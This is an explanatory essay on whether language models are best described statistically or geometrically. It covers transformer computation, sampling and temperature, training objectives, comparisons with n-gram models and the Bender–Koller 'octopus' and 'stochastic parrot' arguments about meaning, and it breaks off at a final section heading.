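# Statistical and Geometric Descriptions of Neural Networks

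## The two descriptions and what a network computes

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of multiplication and addition. Programmers fix the order of the steps. An automatic procedure called training sets the constants in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples. A language model is a neural network whose examples are texts and whose outputs are predictions of what comes next in a text. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer.

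People describe language models in two ways and usually treat the two as rivals. Some call a language model a probability machine for text, which outputs likely words one after another. This phrase is a loose version of "probabilistic automation systems", the term Bender and Inie (2026) prefer to "AI" in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. Others say the model contains a geometric structure that accounts for what it can do, a description that comes from Gladd's *Why educators should care that LLMs aren't stochastic parrots*.

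The parrot in that title is the statistical side's best-known slogan, which Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, introduced in 2021. In its newspaper form, as in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), a chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most probable in a conversation and understands none of it. Lisikh, in *The AI reasoning myth*, an opinion piece, goes further and allows the models no rules and no logic at all. On the other side, the research company Goodfire lists shapes that researchers have found inside networks, such as a loop for the months of the year, and in *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". (Goodfire's research programme depends on that being so.)

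Gladd accepts that training works on statistical patterns and that the models lack understanding. The disagreement is over whether the trained model is a compressed frequency table or something with a form of its own. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the academic version of this dispute, in which some attribute human-like capacities to the models and others see only shallow pattern matching, and traces it to old disagreements about what language and cognition are. Both sides are describing the same arithmetic, which anyone can follow.

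### One prompt through a transformer

The transformer that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) present as standard in *Speech and Language Processing* works through tokens from left to right and predicts the next one. Tokens are common words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Suppose the prompt "The city of Paris is" splits into five tokens, one for each word.

For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The first step is to look up the vectors for the five tokens. The model must also account for word order, since "Paris is the city of" contains the same five words. Some designs add numbers that depend on position to the vectors, and others include position in the next step, attention.

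Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model multiplies the vector by three grids of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "is", it takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each position up to and including "is". A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a large number when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The model divides these dot products by a constant, converts them into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. If the weight on "Paris" were 0.7, most of the sum would come from the value vector at "Paris", and information about which city the sentence concerns would reach the last position, where the model computes the next word. Real models run many such comparisons in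 parallel.

The feedforward stage comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a grid of weights, adds constants, applies a simple function to every entry and multiplies by a second grid. The classic choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, though many recent models use smoother variants. Without such a function, stacking feedforward stages would gain nothing, because any number of them in a row would amount to a single multiplication.

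Both stages add their result to the vector that came in, so each stage makes a correction to a running sum. This addition is called a residual connection, or skip connection. For example, suppose the input is (1, 2) and a simplified stage, with no second grid, turns it into (−1, 1.5), which ReLU changes to (0, 1.5). With a residual connection, the stage adds this to the input and passes on (1, 3.5). Without one, it would pass on (0, 1.5), and the 1 would be lost.

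A layer is one step in a network's computation that takes in vectors and outputs new ones. In a transformer, a layer usually means an attention stage plus a feedforward stage, and a large model has dozens of layers. The list of numbers a layer outputs for one input, or for each token position in a transformer, is called an activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper and three specify a point in a room, an activation vector with 4,000 entries specifies a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. Nobody can picture this space, but distances and angles in it follow the same formulas as in three dimensions.

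After the last layer, the model uses its activation vector at "is" to score every token in the vocabulary. In the usual design, each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the activation vector. The score is geometric because a dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors times the cosine of the angle between them. It is also statistical because the difference between two tokens' scores, before any later adjustment, is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This does little to support either side, since both descriptions also fit the simplest statistical classifier with two weights. Arguing for geometric structure therefore requires more than the fact that vectors have angles.

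### Where chance enters

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the operator chooses. Let the vocabulary have only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and let T be 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by the total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by another temperature first gives different probabilities:

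| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 1.01.) As T falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, all three probabilities approach one third. The order of the tokens by probability never changes. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes how very peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and very flat ones to incoherent text.

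The program draws a token at random only at this point, using these probabilities. It appends the token to the prompt and runs the longer text through the model to get the next one, repeating this until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The University of Washington course slides *Large Language Models* use invented continuations of the Paris prompt to show how much the drawing method matters. Always taking the most likely token, called greedy decoding, gives "the capital of France". Drawing from the full distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". The second example is exaggerated, but a real vocabulary does contain a great many unlikely tokens whose small probabilities add up. Nucleus sampling excludes them by keeping only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the total probability. With a share of 0.9, the three-token example loses its last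 token, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

In principle, everything before the draw is a fixed function of the prompt, so the same five tokens and the same network weights always give the same activation vectors and probabilities. In practice, parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the slight differences in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more probable. Attention also uses softmax, but the network doesn't sample from the attention weights. Greedy decoding involves no draw, and an ordinary draw repeats exactly if the operator fixes the starting value of the random-number generator.

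Temperature acts after the layers have finished, so within a single step it changes the odds of drawing each token but not the activation vectors. Gladd's description of it as widening a radius of exploration through the model's structured space is therefore misleading for a single step. The description fits better over many steps, because an unusual token, once drawn, becomes part of the input and changes the next computation.

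Chance also plays a part earlier, in training. The weights usually start from random values, and the standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts them on small, randomly chosen batches of examples. A commenter on Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) quotes a co-author of the 2021 parrot paper, who points to this procedure when explaining the technology behind the metaphor. Unlike the draw, this randomness affects which function the model ends up computing, and it is over before anyone types a prompt.

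An image classifier usually makes no random draw. It passes the brightness values of a picture through its layers to compute softmax probabilities for labels such as "cat" and "dog", and the program reports the label with the highest probability. The same picture gets the same label each time. The image of weighted dice, which Gladd gives as the popular account of language models, does not describe this process, although the classifier, like a language model, outputs probabilities and learns its weights from data.

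### Shapes, and the hypothesis that data has one

If each activation vector is treated as a point, the vectors for many inputs form a cloud that may have a shape. A shape's geometry and topology are easy to confuse. Geometry concerns distances and angles, while topology concerns the properties that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. Stretching a round rubber band into a long oval changes its geometry but not its topology, because the band is still one closed loop around one hole. Cutting the band changes its topology too.

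Goodfire's example of the months includes a topological claim and a geometric one. The topological claim is that the months form a loop, so that going forward from December leads back to January. The geometric claim is that the loop is roughly circular, with similar distances between neighbouring months. If the loop were badly squashed, the first claim would still be true but the second would be false. Some researchers study the topology separately. For example, *Hidden Holes* (Fitz, Romero and Schneider, 2026) tracks it across the layers of language models and during training.

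A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up. The surface of the Earth is one, which is why a street map can ignore the planet's curvature. A thin garden hose with its ends joined is another, if we ignore its thickness, because any short piece looks like a straight line. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because its crossing looks like an X at any magnification. The dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The hose has one dimension and the Earth's surface has two, although both sit in three-dimensional space. Distance between points on a manifold can be measured through the surrounding space or along the manifold itself. If the hose is coiled, two points on neighbouring coils can be a centimetre apart across the gap and several metres apart along the hose.

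The manifold hypothesis applies this idea to data. As Olah puts it in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), the hypothesis is that natural data forms lower-dimensional manifolds in the space that contains it. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static, and images of handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of it. Olah argues that, in theory, this part should be smooth because gradually shifting or enlarging an object, or changing the light, traces a continuous curve through the space of images. He also cites experimental evidence from Carlsson and colleagues, who found that small patches of images form a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside.

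Goodfire's researchers trained a small network on images of a simulated car in a valley. The vectors for different positions of the car lay along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. A one-dimensional arrangement was to be expected because only the car's position varied between images, but there is no such guarantee for photographs of the real world.

The manifold hypothesis remains a hypothesis, and it is hard to state precisely. A sufficiently winding curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the hypothesis is meaningful only if the manifold has few dimensions and bends gently enough for a modest sample to reveal it. Real data may also mix pieces of different dimension or cross itself like a figure eight. Text poses another problem, because no continuous path of sentences leads from "Paris" to "London" as a path of images leads from a dim room to a bright one.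 For language, the natural place to look for manifolds is among the activation vectors, which can vary smoothly. Whether the hypothesis is plausible is a separate question from how it fares in tests on trained networks. Olah writes that if one believes the hypothesis, then a classifier's job is to separate tangled manifolds.

### What "merely" leaves open

Someone who calls a model "merely statistical" is answering three questions at once. The easiest is how the model produces its output. For text, it performs a fixed computation, followed in most uses by a random draw. Lisikh and Goodfire could both accept this description.

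The statistical description leaves open what is inside the network. A table of stored sums and a procedure for adding can give identical probabilities for the token after "3 + 5 =", and differ only on sums missing from the table. Gladd gives the example of a crystal, which atomic forces determine completely but whose structure one can still ask about. People arguing about whether language models are parrots tend to switch between questions of this sort. Manheim complains that when one version of the parrot claim is refuted, critics can move to another without saying so, and sets out to list the versions separately.

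The third question is what would count as understanding, a word the two sides use differently. Goodfire's researchers mean their own understanding of the network. By their account, fully grasping its representations and computations would let them know exactly when it will fail. El Español asks about the model's understanding of text, and Bender answers in the interview that readers imagine a mind behind the words where none exists. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the parrot passage, takes the phrase to mean roughly a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Even if researchers could map every curve in a model and predict each of its errors, neither Bender's objection nor Salvaggio's would be weaker.

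## What it means to call a network statistical

Someone who calls a language model statistical may be making any of four claims:

1. Sampling: a program draws the output at random.
2. Distribution: the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. Fitting: training adjusted the model to reduce its prediction errors on a body of text.
4. Recall: the model works by looking up how often sequences of words occurred in that text.

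The claims about sampling, distribution and fitting are true of a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Sampling matters least, because it happens outside the network and greedy decoding doesn't use it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) advises against the phrase "predict the next best word" for the same reason. The recall claim is the contentious one, and it doesn't follow from the other three.

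Very different programs can give the same probabilities, as with the table of stored sums and the procedure for adding. For example, a text might consist only of 0s and 1s, with each digit 1 if the previous three add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise. One program could store a table with a row for each of the eight possible runs of three digits, listing the digit that followed it in the training text. Another could add the three digits and check whether the sum is odd. Fitting to the same text could produce either program, but only the first retrieves stored data. If the rule used the previous 100 digits, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows, while the adding program would hardly change.

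### The training objective

In pretraining, the model reads some text and gives a probability q to the token that actually comes next. The loss for that token is −log q. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for a probability of 0.01 and 0 for a probability of 1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

Let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows a certain context, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context is the cross-entropy:

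H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Since −log q(x) equals −log p(x) + log [p(x) / q(x)], the sum splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise. Suppose "a cup of" continues with "tea" in 70% of cases, "coffee" in 20% and "sugar" in 10%, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy is then 0.887, the sum of an entropy of 0.802 and a divergence of 0.085, and better training can remove only the divergence.

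The objective therefore determines which distribution is best, namely p, but not how a program should compute it. Two programs that output the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever method they use to compute them.

Because p comes from a finite body of text, it gives probability 1 to whatever followed a context that occurs there only once. A table that lists every complete context with its continuations would therefore achieve the lowest possible training loss, by pure recall. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, notes that the objective roughly pushes a model towards such a table. But the table has no entry for a context outside the training text, and the training loss doesn't measure predictions for one. A network's behavior on new text depends on its design and training procedure as well as on the objective.

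*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes the sceptical point that minimising cross-entropy does not force a model to respect logical implications. That is correct, but minimising cross-entropy doesn't force a model to rely on recall either.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers usually then train a model on example conversations, with the same loss as before. Many follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole responses and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. Training then makes high-reward responses more probable, without using an existing text to supply the correct next token. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from checking whether an answer is right or code runs.

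A common version subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best distribution over responses y is then

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is the earlier model's probability for the response, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2, the rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The new optimum gives the wrong answer 0.35 and the right one 0.65, although nothing about the frequency of either in the training text has changed.

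After this stage, the model still defines a distribution and a program still samples from it. The fitting claim holds only in a looser sense, because training has fitted the model to rewards as well as to text. Saying that the model outputs likely text also becomes much less informative, since the text may be likely only by the model's own probabilities. These changes don't refute the recall claim, because a developer could reweight a table of counts by the same formula.

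### Why a table of counts runs out

The n-gram model is an exact version of the recall claim. It predicts a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. It estimates a candidate's probability by counting how often the training text contains those tokens followed by the candidate, then dividing by how often it contains those tokens. A unigram model uses only the overall frequency of each token, a bigram model uses one preceding token, and a trigram model uses two.

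A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, sequences of five tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues (*Infini-gram*, 2024) used 5 trillion tokens of text to build what they describe as the largest n-gram model ever built. Even if every five-token sequence in that text were different, the text would contain only about one in 60 billion of the possible sequences.

The ratio overstates the problem because nearly all the possible sequences are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only plausible sequences, where the first token can be any token but each later one has a much smaller number of options, b. If b is 100, which is only a guess, there are about 5 × 10¹² plausible five-token sequences, about as many as there are tokens in the Infini-gram collection. There are about 5 × 10²² plausible ten-token sequences, too many for any table to hold.

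Measurements on real text are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues took documents from outside a 360-billion-token training set and, at each token, looked for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the training set. The median run was six tokens, and more than 90% of the tokens had a run of at least four. So short contexts usually occur in the training set, but a context of several hundred tokens almost never does.

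For a new context, the n-gram formula gives zero divided by zero. The standard remedy is backoff, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes as repeatedly dropping the oldest token until the remaining context has a match. A table with backoff can always produce a prediction, but only by discarding earlier text. After "The keys that Maria left on the kitchen table", the verb should be plural, but a model that has backed off to "the kitchen table" will favour "is". The counting argument therefore rules out a table of complete contexts, but not a system of short counts with backoff.

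*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) explains that if nothing is known in advance about how context affects the next token, no method can learn at a faster rate than an n-gram estimator, which relies on counts. To learn faster, a model must use some regularity that lets it apply evidence from one context to another. For example, it can give similar words nearby vectors, so that sentences about tea also inform its predictions about coffee.

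Transformers can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that they learn these models less well than simple counting methods do when the next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary. Such a language has no similarities to exploit, so only recall would help. If transformers were by nature frequency tables, they should be best at this task.

### The Markov chain result

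A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Snakes and ladders is an example, because a piece's next square depends only on its present square and the roll of the dice.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any language model with a finite context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in, is equivalent to a Markov chain. The proof treats the window's contents as the state. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one, so the next window depends only on the present one. To illustrate this, they trained a small transformer with a three-digit window on a sequence of 0s and 1s governed by a rule like the one above. The chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and they could work out its complete table of transition probabilities.

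With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the chain has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nobody stores the full transition table, and the network computes a row only when a prompt calls for it. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues compare 5 × 10¹¹ training tokens with about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, so almost all rows have no examples in the training text. The theorem doesn't explain how the network fills in these rows, because the proof makes no assumption about what happens inside the model. It would apply equally to a backoff table, or to a human expert with fixed opinions who saw only the last 1,000 tokens and remembered nothing else.

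The theorem implies that if generation continues long enough, the influence of the prompt fades and the chain settles into a unique long-run distribution. In the toy model, this took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. For a realistic model, this guarantee is of no practical use. The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in the time it takes to replace every token. Because 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows share a total probability of 1, the smallest is at most 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹, and the guarantee takes effect only after more than 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ tokens.

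A more useful consequence is a limit on what such a model can represent. *Transformers as Markov processes*, from the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's observation that a finite-order chain cannot exactly reproduce some quite simple random languages. A standard example is a sequence in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. Once a block fills the window, the model can't tell whether the number of 1s so far in the block is even or odd, so it can't tell whether a 0 may come next.

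Shalizi doesn't regard the Markov description as an insult. Brad DeLong's *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT* reproduces notes in which Shalizi comments, "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model!?!!?!"

### How far counts reproduce a transformer

In 2024, two sets of experiments tested, in different ways, whether transformers behave in practice like a system of short counts.

Liu and colleagues let n be as large as the data allowed by always using the longest matching run of tokens. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the true next token a probability above 0.5. The unlimited model correctly predicted 47% of tokens in human-written text, and a 5-gram model correctly predicted 29%. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, the unlimited model was correct more than 75% of the time.

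They also mixed its probabilities with those of neural models. This lowered the perplexity of GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters (another word for weights), from 6.51 to 5.85. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so 6.51 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 6.51 equally likely tokens. GPT-J had been trained on the same text that the counts came from, so if it had already absorbed them, mixing them in again should have helped little. It had evidently not retained everything in them. In preliminary tests of generating text, however, the counts sometimes introduced irrelevant tokens that led the text off topic.

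Conversely, Nguyen, at Google DeepMind, measured how often counts match a transformer's own predictions. He used 378 distinct rules, which take up to seven of the most recent tokens and keep each one, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. Each rule's probabilities come from counting what followed matching passages in the training text. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both had the same top token. He did this for a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

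| Agreement with the transformer's top token | TinyStories, 160 million parameters | Wikipedia, 1.4 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 378 rules, selected for each prediction | 79% | 68% |
| Backoff with up to seven tokens | 57% | 44% |

For example, after a sentence beginning "Roxy loved to", the transformer predicted "play", and so did a rule that looked for a full stop, any one token and then "loved to". (The story actually went on with "climb".)

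Selecting the best rule for the 79% figure requires knowing the transformer's prediction, so the rules could not replace the transformer at that level of accuracy. Backoff does not use the transformer's prediction, and its figures are much lower. With 378 rules to choose from, some matches must be luck, but luck can't explain all of them, because the full distributions also became more similar. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, since they give no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. He adds that answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem clearly takes more than rules of this kind.

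### What models learn first

Later work finds that models resemble n-gram models mostly early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 saved snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two designs other than the transformer. The models' predictions correlated best with unigram frequencies at first, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

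Three quantities explained much of the variance in the log-probability a model gave to each word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the peak, early in training, they together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share later dropped, though never below half. It dropped most in the largest Pythia models, which were by then improving on standard benchmarks.

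Counts of five-word sequences predict English fairly well, so anything else that predicts English well will correlate with them. The figure of one half, though large, is therefore not evidence that half of what a model does is recall. Similarity in meaning, which is not a count of word sequences, also contributed even after the n-grams were accounted for.

Better evidence of recall comes from inside the network. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained transformers of up to 1 billion parameters for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights except the token vectors were set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the model's size. In the largest Pythia model they studied, predictions made with 0.17% of the weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.63 for the full network's.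 Removing the bigram weights from a full network made its predictions much worse.

The search can also find sets of this kind in networks with random weights, though with weaker correlations, so finding one is weaker evidence than the effect of removing it. Still, the removal experiment suggests that something close to a bigram model remains inside transformers long after their overall predictions have stopped resembling bigram predictions.

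This progression from simple to complex statistics also occurs outside language. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first rely on averages and relations between pairs of values, and only later on more complex patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, showed that networks early in training do well on artificial data that shares only the simple statistics of the real data, and later lose this ability. For text, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built copies of a data set that preserve relations among only a limited number of tokens at a time. Their transformers stopped improving on the simpler relations while still learning the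 more complex ones.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much context a model needs to reach 90% of its full-context performance on individual tokens. It finds that models learn tokens that need less context earlier, and that the delay keeps growing for tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a theoretical study of simplified transformers that count sequences within the prompt, offers a possible reason. In these transformers, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss around solutions that use too little context, so training can linger there.

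The reason could also lie in the data. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that networks may learn common patterns first, and that common patterns may happen to be simple ones. Simple patterns are also not always superficial. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), models trained on invented grammars learned the broadest word categories first and the finer subdivisions later. If recall came first, we would expect the models to learn how particular words behave before grouping similar ones. The invented grammars are much tidier than English, so it is unclear how far this result applies to English.

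Word frequency, at least, leaves a clear trace in models of natural text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that several families of trained models encode it along a single direction in representation space, which appears within a few thousand steps of training. Information about sequences is harder to find. The logarithm of a bigram probability is the sum of two terms:

log p(next | previous) = log p(next) + PMI(next; previous)

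Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the part of the bigram probability that depends on the previous token. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained probes, small models that predict a quantity from another model's activation vectors. The probes recovered word frequency best, followed by the full bigram probability, and recovered PMI much less well. A probe can therefore seem to recover knowledge of bigrams when much of what it recovers is word frequency.

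### Models with a lookup table built in

In 2026 the recall claim became literally true of part of a deployed model. The Chinese company DeepSeek's report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes lookup tables with 196 billion parameters, indexed by the last two, three or four tokens. The tables hold vectors learned in training, not counts. *The COUNT* (2026) is closer to a classical n-gram model. It uses a fixed table of the most frequent continuations, which the program converts into a vector and adds to the transformer's input.

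DeepSeek calls the module in its model Engram and presents it as a way to separate memorisation from computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced the design, a model with Engram did better on tests with long inputs than a comparable model without it, after the same amount of training computation. This may seem surprising, because the table holds only two- and three-token sequences. One plausible explanation is that an ordinary transformer uses part of its capacity to recognise names and stock phrases, and the table frees that capacity for other work.

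As *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains, the network compares each vector it retrieves from the table with its own activation vector, which reflects the wider context, and multiplies the retrieved contribution by a number that depends on how well the two vectors match. This number tends to be high for names and fixed phrases. When the table and the context conflict, the number reduces the table's contribution.

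## The argument that language models only recombine word forms

A network could compute its answers without a table of remembered text and still produce sentences that have no meaning for it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that this is true of every language model. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, so their argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a Twitter discussion in 2018.

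The argument has four steps:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. A system trained only on form cannot learn that relation.
4. The system's text therefore has no meaning for it, however fluent the text is, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with words. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

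Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Listeners combine it with what they know about the situation to work out what the speaker intends. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person has to realise this means slipping a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that form alone contains too little information to learn either kind of meaning.

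### The octopus

Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O is good at finding statistical patterns but knows no English and can't see the islands. In time, it learns to predict B's replies very accurately, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

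O can handle small talk because its replies only have to fit the conversation. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can send the kind of praise B used to send after similar messages. Then a bear attacks. A has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller conclude that O never learned meaning. A believed the earlier replies because people assume that whoever writes English has something in mind.

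Designing a weapon also takes practical reasoning, so O's failure could have another cause. Bender and Koller therefore add two narrower cases. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that both tests seem unfair, and argue that this is because the training data contain nothing that connects code with its results or words with pictures.

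O has overheard only two people, while a large language model has trained on the writing of millions, including advice about bears. Bender and Koller reply that more text still provides only form. They also argue that O could not keep producing plausible replies without learning meaning, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They assume that recall is the only alternative to understanding. O might instead find rules that work for new messages, as a procedure for adding works for new sums, and still not understand the messages in Bender and Koller's sense.

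### The parrot

The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues is mainly about the costs and harms of ever larger models, and it takes its account of meaning from Bender and Koller. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". It calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance.

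The phrase has a fairly clear definition, although *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that nobody defined it clearly. The definition combines a claim about mechanism with a claim about meaning. The first claim, that models stitch word forms together, is close to the recall claim, and comparisons with word counts can test it. In these comparisons, short runs of words account for many of a transformer's predictions, but far from all. The comparisons can't test whether the output means anything to the model.

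Bender and colleagues also write that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They say it couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do so. This may be a good reason to deny intent, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the network contains a model of the world, since one might develop in training because it improves text prediction. To find out whether a network contains one, researchers have to examine its activation vectors, as they did with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on moves from the board game Othello.

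Bender and Koller also support the sceptical view with two experimental studies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its performance fell to chance when researchers added altered questions so that certain words no longer hinted at the answer. On another data set, which researchers designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap, BERT scored well below chance. The studies give good reason to distrust high scores on a single test, but they cover only one model and particular tasks, so they can't rule out that another system trained on form could do better.

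### Does meaning need a link to the world?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or its relations to other concepts, and reject the definition of meaning as a link to something outside language. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of justice, prime numbers and quarks, none of which people perceive directly, and points out that a system can learn relations between concepts from text.

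Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it has meanings of this kind, and that the only way to find out is to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, the geometry of a representation space is direct evidence about meaning, because distances and angles between activation vectors are relations between internal states.

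Bender and Koller anticipated part of this objection. They accept that a system might learn something like deep grammatical structure from form alone, but say that calling that structure meaning ignores that people use language to convey intents.

Another difficulty is that the same relations may fit more than one set of things. Suppose a learner knows nothing about the names of the days except that they follow one another in a cycle of seven. If we shift every name by one day, the relations still hold, so they can't determine which name belongs to which day. Learning that the shops close on Sunday would settle this, but only if the learner's words "shop" and "close" already refer to the right things. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a rich enough set of relations could connect all its words to the world at once, without outside help.

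*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), by Mandelkern and Linzen, concerns reference, the connection between a name and the thing it names. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument as follows. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the connection. A sceptic can answer that training on a community's texts doesn't make a model a member of it, especially if membership requires intending to use words as others do. Even if the name refers, Bender and Koller would still ask what intent lies behind its use.

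In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object to treating meaning and understanding as single, uniform things. They think language models acquire a structural kind of understanding, and they see no theoretical reason why it shouldn't count as real. Bender and Koller present their definition of meaning as a working definition, so their conclusion holds at most for meaning in that sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language technology specialists agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

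### Text as a trace of the world

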